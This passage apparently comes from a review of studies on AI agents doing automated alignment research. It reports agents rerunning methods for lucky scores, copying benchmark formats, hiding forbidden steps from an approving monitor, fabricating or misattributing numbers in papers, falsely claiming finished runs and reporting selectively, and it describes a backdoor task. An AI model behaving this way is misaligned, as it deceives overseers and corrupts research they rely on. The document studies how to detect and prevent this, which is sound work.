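### Which parts of the system helped

Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with parts of the system removed, and compared the best scores after 150 methods:

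| Forum | Literature review | Internet | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 23.3% |
| no | yes | yes | 17.1% |
| yes | yes | no | 29.4% |
| yes | no | no | 20.7% |

Removing the forum lowered the result from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%, with neither team having internet access. Both effects are plausible, since agents with more written material have less to rediscover. But the table is weak evidence that any particular part helps, because each row is a single run and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these gaps. The team that lacked only internet access even scored higher than the complete system, which is probably luck.

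Agents also tended to follow the literature closely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published approach. To see whether agents could move further from published work, Chen and colleagues ran two searches that accepted only methods an AI judge found surprising. On sycophancy, the best surprising method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% in the ordinary search, but it did worse in the Petri audit. On power seeking, the best surprising method matched the ordinary search's benchmark score and did much better in the audit.

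### Cheating that the monitors found

After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. Some fell into more than one category:

- In 26 cases, the agent ran an unchanged method again and hoped for a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
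- In 10 cases, it built training data that copied the format of a benchmark.
- In 8 cases, it tried to disguise a forbidden step from the monitor that approves methods.

Only one of these methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The one that did was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. The design also blocked some of the tricks from the nine-agent experiment. Agents now submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they can't change one answer at a time to find out which are correct.

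Mini-papers cannot prevent an agent from repeating a method until it gets a lucky result, because the description of the method is still accurate. Retraining the leading methods with new seeds would be a better safeguard.

The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning. A model that cheated without writing about it would be much harder to catch. Chen and colleagues also note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

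### Claude Sonnet 5 trains an early Opus 4.8

In the main experiments, a strong model trained much weaker ones, but if AI systems are to align their successors, a weaker model will have to train a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and the score came from Petri audits of all ten failures. The evaluator rejected methods that made any failure significantly worse, or that made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests or to notice that it was being tested.

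In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

That comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it had to address only the ten failures in the audit and picked its winner by the audit score, while production training has to prepare a model for everything its users may ask. The trial is also a mild test of weaker models supervising stronger ones, because the two models are close in ability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the early Opus 4.8 scores 158. Still, the result suggests that a small amount of well-chosen data can fix a good part of the problems these audits measure, even in a frontier model.

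### A narrower title

The two versions of the paper report the same main results but describe them differently:

| First version | Revised version |
|---|---|
| Agents "reliably mitigate alignment failures" | They "mitigate well-characterized alignment failures" |
| They do so while "preserving" general capability | They do so while "largely preserving" it |
| Researchers developed "methods" | Researchers developed "one-shot methods" |
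| An "objective benchmark" decides whether a fix works | "Pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" decide |

The version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog keeps the broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the phrase "objective benchmark", but its summary uses "largely preserving".

The revised wording fits the evidence better, because instruction-following got worse in every case and the researchers had no chance to improve their ideas. "Objective" was also too strong, because people had chosen the benchmarks and checked each one by reading about 25 questions and 25 model answers. The new title matches the first version's abstract, which described automation as practical only for "well-characterized failures".

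### Failures without a benchmark

Agents in this system can work only on a failure that somebody has turned into a score. New failures have no benchmark yet, and rare ones hardly show up in tests. The benchmarks in this study average about 200 examples. If a model deceived users once in 100,000 conversations, 200 test conversations would have a 99.8% chance of containing no deception. The untrained model would then score perfectly, and the agents would have no gap to close. Chen and colleagues excluded any benchmark on which the untrained model already scored 0.9 or more.

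Other failures may appear only when a model has worked on a task for days. An agent can try 150 methods if each takes half an hour to train and about as long to test, but not if each test takes a week. Chen and colleagues therefore see a risk that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. They also did not test whether the improvements last through the further training on other tasks that a model would normally get before release.

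They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of models will have, and building tools that turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test. Such tools could give agents more to work on, but somebody would still have to judge whether each new test measures the right behaviour, which no benchmark can determine.

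## Arcadia Impact's case studies: what researchers missed in the logs

Someone also has to judge how agents reached a result, and even a researcher who knows the task well can get this wrong. In August 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three examples in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. The team has eight members in London and works closely with the UK AI Security Institute, which helps fund it (Draganov and Robertson, 2026, *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*).

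### How a run works

The team's system, ARCH, gives four to six Claude agents a research task and explains how their work will be scored. A run usually lasts about 16 hours. The agents submit findings as pull requests, or proposed additions to a shared repository. Each pull request includes a hypothesis and a result. ARCH scores every pull request on a held-out test and posts the score on a leaderboard. Agents can read each other's pull requests and the comments on them.

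One run produces a couple of hundred pull requests. Reading 200 of them at ten minutes each would take a person about 33 hours, twice as long as the run itself.

### Questioning a copy of the agent

The team has tried to judge runs by their scores, by surveys of the researchers and by detailed analysis of transcripts. The best tool it has found so far is the check-in. Partway through a run, the team copies an agent's conversation and asks the copy what its current goal is and whether it would behave differently without other agents, a leaderboard or a single winner. A judge model compares the answers and the agent's behaviour with what the researcher wanted, and gives a score from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the intended outcome).

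Only the copy receives the questions, so they don't affect the original agent. The team can also do check-ins on stored conversations after a run ends.

The team acknowledges that the copy may lie. A commenter on the post pointed out that the wording of the second question hints that competition may be distorting the agent's behaviour, so a low score could partly reflect that wording. The commenter considered the pull requests stronger evidence because they show what the agent did. The team has not published a comparison between check-in scores and human labels, so it is unclear how much misbehaviour check-ins miss.

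Even so, the team found that simply asking the agent works surprisingly well. One reason may be that agents often recognise their own cheating. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut. For six of the seven, a judge model found signs that the agent was aware of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs in which it cheated. But the agents varied widely in how they described what they had done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned the validity of its method in 34.7% of these runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in only 1.1%. DeepSeek usually presented the shortcut as a success. Check-ins that work on Claude may therefore reveal less about other models.

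### Synthetic concepts: cheating in a good run

In the first case, agents looked for ways to teach a model bundles of invented concepts. A bundle might link the colour red, dogs and triangles. A model that has learned the bundle should be able to fill in the missing parts when given only some of them. The score was accuracy on held-out data, provided the model stayed coherent.

A researcher who knew the task well reported that the run had gone well and that all the agents had stayed focused. The scores had also risen in steady steps. The team then looked at the moments when check-in scores dropped, and found three problems:

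- One agent abandoned its own work to copy a competitor.
- Another called the public test "uninformative" and began optimising directly against the held-out one.
- A third decided that the held-out score was mostly noise, and submitted at least ten nearly identical configurations in a row in the hope of a lucky result.

The team calls the last of these lottery-farming. In the check-in, the agent's copy said that the competition counted each finalist's best score, and that without the competition it would have stopped much earlier. The scoring rule was partly responsible, because keeping the best of many noisy scores rewards repetition.

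It also makes progress harder to judge. If all submissions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the *n*th submission has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new record. The expected number of records in 200 submissions is then

```
1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/200 ≈ 5.9
```

Even if nothing had improved, a chart of the best score so far would climb by luck in about five steps after the first submission. In Arcadia's run, much of the rise was probably real, since the team thinks the cheating did little harm to the overall result, but the chart alone can't show which steps were luck.

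### Backdoors: a score that was too easy

The second task was to plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The backdoor had to survive random fine-tuning, and it could not reduce the model's general capability. Agents submitted trained models, and ARCH applied the same fine-tuning to each before testing it.

The agents reached the top of the scale almost immediately, then devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods. They eventually found a way to install backdoors that random fine-tuning does not remove. The team judged this result correct and useful.

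The team calls this by far its most successful run, and says its best runs generally come when agents do not put hill-climbing first. It suggests that the agents were free to pursue the task's purpose because they had nothing more to gain from the score. That may be right, although the agents were still hill-climbing, on tests they had written themselves. It probably also helped that a harder test was easy to think of, since a backdoor meant to survive fine-tuning can be tested with stronger fine-tuning.

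Agents don't always design good tests when left alone. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for research agents. When Muse Spark had to choose the subject itself, it built a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, which made it nearly useless for comparing strong models. When researchers supplied a detailed specification and selected sources, Opus 5 scored 65.9 on one benchmark and 84.4 on another. Arcadia's agents had an amount of guidance between these two, because people had told them what the backdoor should withstand and they only had to find a harder test of whether it did.

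### An essay scored by language models

In the third case, the agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude has "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers adopt Claude's opinions about AI safety by talking to it. There was no obvious way to measure success, so LLM judges scored the post on several criteria.

After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed except in its wording and sentence order. The agents had worked out almost immediately how the judges operated and how noisy they were. On one part of the score, which was based on a debate, the same text received 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. All the agents ended up resubmitting the same work repeatedly to get a lucky score.

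The researchers intervened three times, and each time the agents soon went back to lottery-farming:

| What the researchers did | How the agents responded |
|---|---|
| Asked them, in comments on pull requests, to try new things | Made slightly larger changes to the wording, which did not raise the score |
| Changed the weights in the score | Worked out that half the score now came from the debate, ran debates on local models and concluded that the scores were noisy |
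| Supplied the researcher's own version of the post | Submitted it and saw that it did not score highly |

The team says the agents ignored its instructions, and attributes this to a conflict with the original prompt to maximise the score. The agents' responses fit this explanation, since they seem to have tried each change and dropped it when it did not raise their score.

The way the correction reached them may also have mattered. It arrived in pull request comments, where agents also read what other agents write. Xu and Wu's work on outdated instruction files suggests that models give less weight to text they read through tools than to their instructions. A correction in the prompt might have worked better, but none of the three interventions tested this.

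Advice in the middle of a run can help when following it also improves the agent's score. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the agent's goal was to build a benchmark that other models found difficult. After five rounds it had stalled, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. The researchers then split the run into two branches, giving one three concrete instructions, including to set tasks that take several hours, and letting the other continue without advice. Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2 with the advice and 88.1 without it. This is only one pair of runs, but the advice served the agent's goal, whereas Arcadia's agents would have had to give up chances at a higher score to follow advice.

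The team later repeated the essay task with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5. This run had no interventions and lasted 16 hours, up from six. The agents again resubmitted identical work, and the researcher dismissed the whole rerun. This time the check-ins revealed useful work that the researcher had missed. One agent, restarted with an empty context window, stopped resubmitting its rivals' pull requests and collected data from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Others used outside models to test their claims. At least one of these agents went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place.

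### Why people misread the logs

The researcher's impression was too favourable in the first case and too harsh in the rerun of the third. The team suspects that people form an opinion of a run and then ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect. With a couple of hundred pull requests to search, they can find examples of either good work or cheating. The team has not measured this effect. One could test it by giving several researchers the same logs, after telling half of them that the run had gone well and half that it had gone badly.

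A neutral question helps only if the AI reader finds the relevant passage. Li and colleagues tested this with HackBench, a set of 169 research transcripts that all contain reward hacking. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. Claude Opus 5, the best of the eight models tested, found on average 73% of the hacking commands in a transcript, and 70% of the commands it flagged were part of a hack.

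This is a demanding test, because a reader can notice that something is wrong without naming the exact command. But every transcript contains a hack, so the results don't show how often a model would raise a false alarm about an honest run. In 128 of the transcripts, a language model inserted the hack into honest work, and such hacks may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

The agents' own descriptions become less useful as a run goes on. Arcadia's team found that the agents' language always drifts until outsiders can't understand it. Late in the backdoor run, the title of one pull request included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". A reader can guess that the agents were testing two ingredients, separately and together, and that one combination was still missing. But "keying" and "meta" seem to be the agents' shorthand,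 and a reader who doesn't know what they mean can't judge whether the comparison was sensible.

Researchers have deliberately produced a more extreme version of this drift. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents communicated over several rounds with a budget of either 150 or 2,000 characters. With the small budget and a chance to discuss earlier rounds, their messages became less and less like English, and different runs produced different languages. Agents with the large budget had no need to depart from English. Arcadia mentions no such limit on its agents and thinks they may be too absorbed in their work to write naturally.

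As a remedy, a reader of Arcadia's post suggested that the research agent submit instructions for its method, and that a separate agent carry them out and receive the score. The instructions would then have to make sense to someone who had not followed the run. Chen and colleagues' mini-papers serve a similar purpose. One weakness is that the second agent may be a copy of the first and understand terse instructions that a person could not.

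### How far the cases generalise

The reruns were surprisingly similar to the original runs. When the team repeated the backdoor task with one agent fewer, the agents again found the score too easy, built stronger attacks and tried equivalent strategies. In both runs of the essay task, the agents found the same unusual evidence without anyone suggesting it. They noticed that one of the tests for Inspect, the evaluation framework, had a Claude model written into its code, and they calculated what share of the changes to Inspect's code came from Claude.

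A single rerun is limited evidence that a behaviour is reliable. An agent that cheats in 70% of runs will cheat in both of two runs about half the time. Prasad and colleagues repeated each condition ten times and found that the same agent cheated only some of the time on tasks with the same structure. Arcadia's team also finds it hard to predict which tasks will lead to cheating, so its experience with one task may help little with the next.

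The team chose the three cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common cheating is. For comparison, Chen and colleagues flagged 2.4% of their agents' methods. The study also had no control group, such as agents doing the same task without a leaderboard. The essay task fixed the conclusion in advance, and the team notes that agents told to argue for one side may have inferred that misrepresentation was acceptable.

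But lottery-farming can also occur without rival agents or a one-sided task. The reader who suggested the separate agent had asked Claude Fable to write a program that redraws images with polygons. The reader told Claude that the true goal was to do well on a hidden test set and that the visible scores were only proxies. Claude's last 13 submissions were still variations of one algorithm with different random seeds. The reader had also required 20 submissions, so Claude may partly have been filling its quota.

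Prasad and colleagues' experiment had the controlled comparison that Arcadia's cases lack. In one of their tasks, agents had to predict a number for each row of a table:

```
target = part predictable from the features + offset of the entity + noise
```

The same entities, such as users or devices, appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up an entity's past average, which includes the offset. This raised the public score but didn't help with new entities. Over all tasks, judge models classified 57.1% of decisions about runs as reward hacking. The rate was 60.2% when the instructions mentioned only the score and 54.0% when they warned against such shortcuts. The label is somewhat harsh for agents told only about the score, because looking up averages from the training data broke no stated rule, but the behavior is harder to excuse in agents that were warned.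 Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference either.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, saw little hacking in preliminary experiments when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. They used different models, which may partly explain the disagreement. The kind of shortcut probably matters too, since an agent can mistake looking up an average for ordinary modelling more easily than it can mistake forging a results file for honest work.

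Arcadia plans to release ARCH and wants to collect logs from other teams. It also plans to give some agents a hidden research objective and test whether its oversight methods detect it. Because Arcadia would know which agents had the objective, it could then measure how much the check-ins miss.

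## Wrong and selectively reported numbers in papers written by agents

Agents also write papers about their results, and many readers never open the logs behind them. Suppose an agent writes up the invented sycophancy experiment, adds two variations of its own, and includes this table. The last column shows what a reader would find in the files.

| Version of the model | Caving rate in the paper | What the files contain |
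|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30% | The same figure, in the good log |
| After fine-tuning | 4.0% | 12% in the good log, 4.0% in the faulty one |
| Fine-tuning plus a reminder in the prompt | 7.5% | No run of this version |
| Longer fine-tuning | 8.3% | 20 runs with different seeds, averaging 12%, the lowest at 8.3% |

The 7.5% is a fabrication, because no run produced it. The 4.0% is a misattribution, because it is a real result from the wrong run. The 8.3% is real and comes from the right experiment, but readers who don't know about the other 19 runs will think longer training caused an improvement that was due to luck.

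Each fault needs a different check. Searching the files may reveal the problem with the 7.5% figure. Finding the problem with the 4.0% figure requires comparing the paper's description with the run that produced the number. Only a full list of runs reveals the problem with the 8.3% figure.

### Why 114 of 135 papers failed an integrity check

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished directions from their own work in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification with rules for honest reporting, such as the rule that every number must trace to a log. They had no time limit.

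GPT-6 Astra then judged each of the 135 papers on integrity, completeness, and whether it met the scientist's standard. Of these, 21 passed the integrity check. One of those was also complete, and none met the scientist's standard in full. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, went through the judge's verdicts one criterion at a time:

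| What the judge checked | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| Paper and code describe the same work | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what stayed fixed | 32% |
| The agent kept to the method it stated in advance | 27% |
| The agent ran what it claims to have run | 26% |
| No selective reporting | 5% |
| No results typed into the code by hand | 1% |

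Typical failures were small. One agent wrote that it had trained for 400 epochs (passes through the data) when the logs show 320, and another reported ten random seeds after running nine.

A paper failed if it missed even one of roughly 18 integrity criteria, so the pass rate makes the papers look worse than the individual checks do. If an agent met each criterion 95% of the time, independently, only about 40% of its papers would pass. Strictness is not the only reason for the low pass rate, though, because six of the nine agents still had no passing paper when Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria. The newer models did much better. Claude Opus 5 met 60% of the integrity criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 90%, and GPT-6 Astra met 98%.

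An agent can falsely claim to have completed its work without trying to deceive anyone. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included only one setting. It then wrote a program that checked for finished runs against the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the agent had never started four of the planned runs. Lee and colleagues read 64 agents' transcripts and found overly lenient self-checking of this kind in 58.

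### Real numbers in the wrong place

Earlier work did not separate invented numbers from misattributed ones. MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of machine-learning research, reported "fabricated or invalidated" results in about 80% of cases. This widely cited figure comes from older agents and combines different faults.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the benchmark papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were either settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to a result that matched the paper's description. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six did not appear in the files at all. After correcting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are in the files but mismatched in this way.

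Some of the mix-ups would seriously mislead a reader. One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but in its files that value belongs to the baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on. Other agents reported a single seed's result as an average over three seeds, or a standard deviation as a mean. Even the six missing numbers may not have been invented. An agent may have calculated a value while writing and never saved it, or taken it from earlier literature.

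Both annotators were on the research team. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled, after one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

### Why searching for the number fails

The obvious automatic check, searching the agent's files for the reported value, accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' two samples. Most of the unsupported numbers were misattributed, so their values were in the files.

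Many wrong numbers also match a result in the agent's files by chance. There are about 1,000 three-decimal values between 0 and 1. If the files hold 2,000 results spread evenly over that range, an invented value has an 86% chance of matching at least one. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed reported numbers so that they were certainly wrong, about 88% still matched something.

This weakens the finding that about four in five of the unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. Even if agents had invented all of them, most would still have matched something in the files, and the annotators would have labelled them as coming from the wrong source. One published example, a reported multiplier of 1.57, matches only a line recording how many seconds a step took, which looks like coincidence. The 0.9992 looks like a mix-up, because the file gives that value for the same quantity in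 a competing method. A count of how many of the 47 numbers resemble each example would be better evidence than the 81%.

### How the checker ties a number to a result

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the label on the stored result. It uses no language model and works in six steps:

1. It extracts the paper's decimals, percentages and numbers in scientific notation, if they have at least two significant digits. With each number it keeps the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
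2. It collects the numbers in the agent's result files, with labels such as the field name, column header and file name. It leaves out the code, the agent's notes and the paper itself, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
3. It finds the stored numbers that round to the reported one, ignoring large blocks of raw data.
4. It scores how well the words around the reported number match each label.
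5. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are nearby wrong values. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
6. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

The score is

```
score = shared words / ( √(distinct words in both texts) × √(words around the number) )
```

If the text around the number has 15 different words and the label has six, sharing three words gives a score of 0.18, which passes, while sharing two gives 0.118, which just fails.

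In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in a field named "half_chain_entropy_bits", gave the match a score of 0.38, and certified the number. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in its files, but the best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. The human annotators had reached the same conclusions.

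The word score and the decoys catch different errors. The word score alone raised the share of accepted numbers that were correct from 77% to 92%. The decoys cut the checker's acceptance rate for deliberately wrong values from 18.9% to 1.3%, but they did not increase the share of accepted numbers that were correct.

### What certification means in practice

The checker certified 85 numbers in the labelled samples, and 78 of them (92%) were correct. But it certified only 23% of all the numerical claims. In a paper with 100 such claims, it would certify about 23, one or two of them wrongly. Judging by the final test sample, about 44 of the other 77 would be supported and 33 would not, so a reader who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than not.

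The checker therefore saves a reviewer about a quarter of the work and gives little information about the rest. A language model can help with the remainder. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the annotators, and it accepted 97% of the supported numbers in the test data. Across all the labelled numbers, it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, whereas the checker accepted seven. Of the 52 numbers in the test data that both accepted, 51 were correct.

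Certification doesn't show that the experiment was sound. In the invented table, the checker would probably certify the 4.0%, because the faulty log uses the same field names as the good one and none of them shows that replies were cut off. The checker would skip the number if it were written as 4%, which has only one significant digit. It should also certify the 8.3%, which does come from the experiment the paper describes. The checker works best on mix-ups visible in the labels, such as a baseline's result reported for a new method.

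Applied to 99 of the benchmark papers, it certified 63% of the numbers in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers but only 14% of those in Claude Opus 5.5's, although the official judge had rated the two agents' integrity almost equally. The judge applies two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, and the checked papers by Opus 5.5 contain about 150 numbers each. Perhaps Opus 5.5 reports its main results correctly and is less careful with the other numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call this a hypothesis because they read only 14 of the uncertified numbers, and some of those were traceable.

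### A second judge passes twice as many papers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Opus 5.5 passed seven that Astra had failed, and failed one that Astra had passed.

Each judge was very consistent when it graded the same paper more than once, so random variation explains little of the difference between judges. On average, Opus 5.5 marked 5.4 percentage points fewer of a paper's integrity criteria as failed. When failing one criterion is enough to fail the whole paper, a small difference in leniency can double the pass rate.

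The ranking depended less on the judge. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's models, then in those by Anthropic's, and the most in those by open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's models, which could be favouritism, but with 30 papers the pattern is not statistically significant. Nobody has checked the disputed verdicts by hand, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate. The figure of 21 out of 135 comes from one judge applying one strict rule, and anyone quoting it should mention both.

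### Reporting the best of many runs

The judge rarely recorded selective reporting in these papers, but a judge can recognise selection only if the files show the runs that the agent left out. The clearest evidence comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI that Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers recently published. That method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each was given 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method that beat a strong existing one.

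When they made little progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckier results. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's write-up did not mention them.

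According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents picked the best result separately for each dataset. This inflates the average score more than picking the single best model does. Suppose an agent trains ten equally good models and tests them on four datasets, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The highest average achieved by any one model will be about 0.8 points too high. Averaging the best score on each dataset gives a result about 1.5 points too high, and probably no single model achieved all of those scores.

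Little of the reported gains remained. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. Epoch AI reduced this to 15% after allowing for the method's slower training and counting only the part that fell within the task. The drop reflects both corrections, so it does not measure the effect of selection alone.

The agents also exaggerated how new their methods were. Their write-ups described the methods in detail but barely mentioned the earlier work the agents had drawn on. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, scored highest with a method based partly on SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, although the agent had searched the code for that name.

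InnovationEval covers one invention and a few agents, so it can't show how often agents report results selectively without saying so. Other agents have reported negative results candidly, which suggests that selective reporting depends partly on the task and instructions.

### What carries over to alignment research

Most of this evidence comes from outside alignment, so the exact percentages may not apply to a paper about deception or sycophancy. The benchmark papers are about physics, chemistry and computing, and InnovationEval tests general machine-learning research.

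The conditions that allow these faults are also common in alignment experiments. A project produces many runs with similar names and nearly identical fields, and the agent that ran them writes the report. Runs are also easy to repeat, and both Arcadia's agents and Anthropic's post-training agents repeated them to try to get a better score.

A checker would have better labels to work with in alignment research, because Inspect logs have fixed field names. But many alignment results are counts, such as 36 concessions in 300 conversations, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker ignores whole numbers.

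### Inserting numbers and disclosing decisions

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into a paper directly from the result files instead of retyping them. They expect this to remove most misattribution, but they did not test it. Many agents in the benchmark already inserted some values automatically, and an automatic link can still point to the wrong run.

Outsiders can check a number only if the files are available. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to repeat a run.

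*ACORN* (Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026) proposes a checklist that shows which decisions the agent made, what people verified, and how many ways the data could have been analysed. The agent drafts the answers from its conversation history, and the researchers correct and approve them. No one has yet tested whether the checklist makes reports more accurate. An agent that overlooked a missing run in its paper could easily overlook it in the checklist too.

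### Preregistration

Preregistration means publicly committing to a hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for experiments in which AI models are the subjects, as they are in much alignment research. Researchers using it record the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings, the rules for excluding replies and the instructions for any LLM judge. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, since they may have chosen the final prompt because it gave the result they wanted.

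Vaccaro tested anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. Depending on these choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in the opposite direction. A researcher could report only three models that all show the effect, and readers would think the finding was robust.

The evidence that preregistration works comes from studies of human researchers. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would explain this, but researchers who preregister may also differ from others in other ways. With agents, the main difficulty may be compliance. In the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, agents failed 27% of the checks on whether they had kept to the method they stated in advance. Anthropic's monitors help enforce compliance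 for mini-papers that are frozen before the results come in.

### Repeated independent reanalysis

A team can also have many agents analyse the same data independently to check whether the reported result is typical. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) showed why one analysis may not be enough. Agents received a dataset, a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and a short statement of belief for or against the hypothesis. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. Nobody told the agents to aim for a particular result, but those given opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions.

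The two groups' results were nearly the same in the first round and diverged as the groups chose what to try next. The final choice of what to report widened the gap. A gap remained even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and welfare attitudes.

Reading the reports carefully would not have exposed this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 analyses, and at least two of three human experts approved 31 of 40. An alignment agent told in its instructions that a training method is promising may be in a similar position to these agents.

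Miao and colleagues therefore propose the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and record many analyses. For example, if 200 agents analysed the sycophancy transcripts and six found an improvement at least as large as the paper's, the m-value would be 3%.

In an earlier study of immigration by human research teams, 13.5% of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5% of possible results, and 1.8% were among the most extreme 1%. This suggests some selective reporting. A low m-value doesn't prove that a result is wrong, since an unusual analysis may be the best one. Agreement among copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers.

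Cost is a small obstacle. Each analysis in the main experiments took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 100 would cost about $170. But reanalysis can't correct a bad experiment. Every analysis of the 100-token run, for example, would use the same cut-off replies.

### Experiments meant to refute a claim

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that agents should try to disprove a result before anyone publishes it. In a small demonstration, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same health survey and asked one to find a link between vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. Fa and Culjak conclude that further analysis of old data mostly adds plausible explanations, and that new experiments are needed to decide between them.

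They cite POPPER as evidence that agents can do this. POPPER is a 2025 system that designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis while limiting the rate of false positives. It performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. But POPPER only analyses existing databases, so its results do not show that agents can design good new experiments.

Alignment researchers can often run new experiments more easily than biologists can, because they study models that they can retrain and question again. An agent assigned to refute the 8.3% caving rate could repeat the longer training with 20 new seeds. If the average was near 12% again, the claimed advantage over ordinary fine-tuning would disappear.

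## Agents given unpublished research questions

An open research question is harder than repeating a training run to test a claim, because it requires choosing the data and the measures and deciding when the evidence is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results, a method they call shadow evaluation. The idea came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two members of the team.

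### Why the questions had to be unpublished

An agent with web access can look up a published paper, and its model may have been trained on the paper, as probably happened with GPT-6 Astra on InnovationEval. Neither is possible with unpublished work. The researchers who did the work have also spent months on the question, so they can judge an agent's answer in detail.

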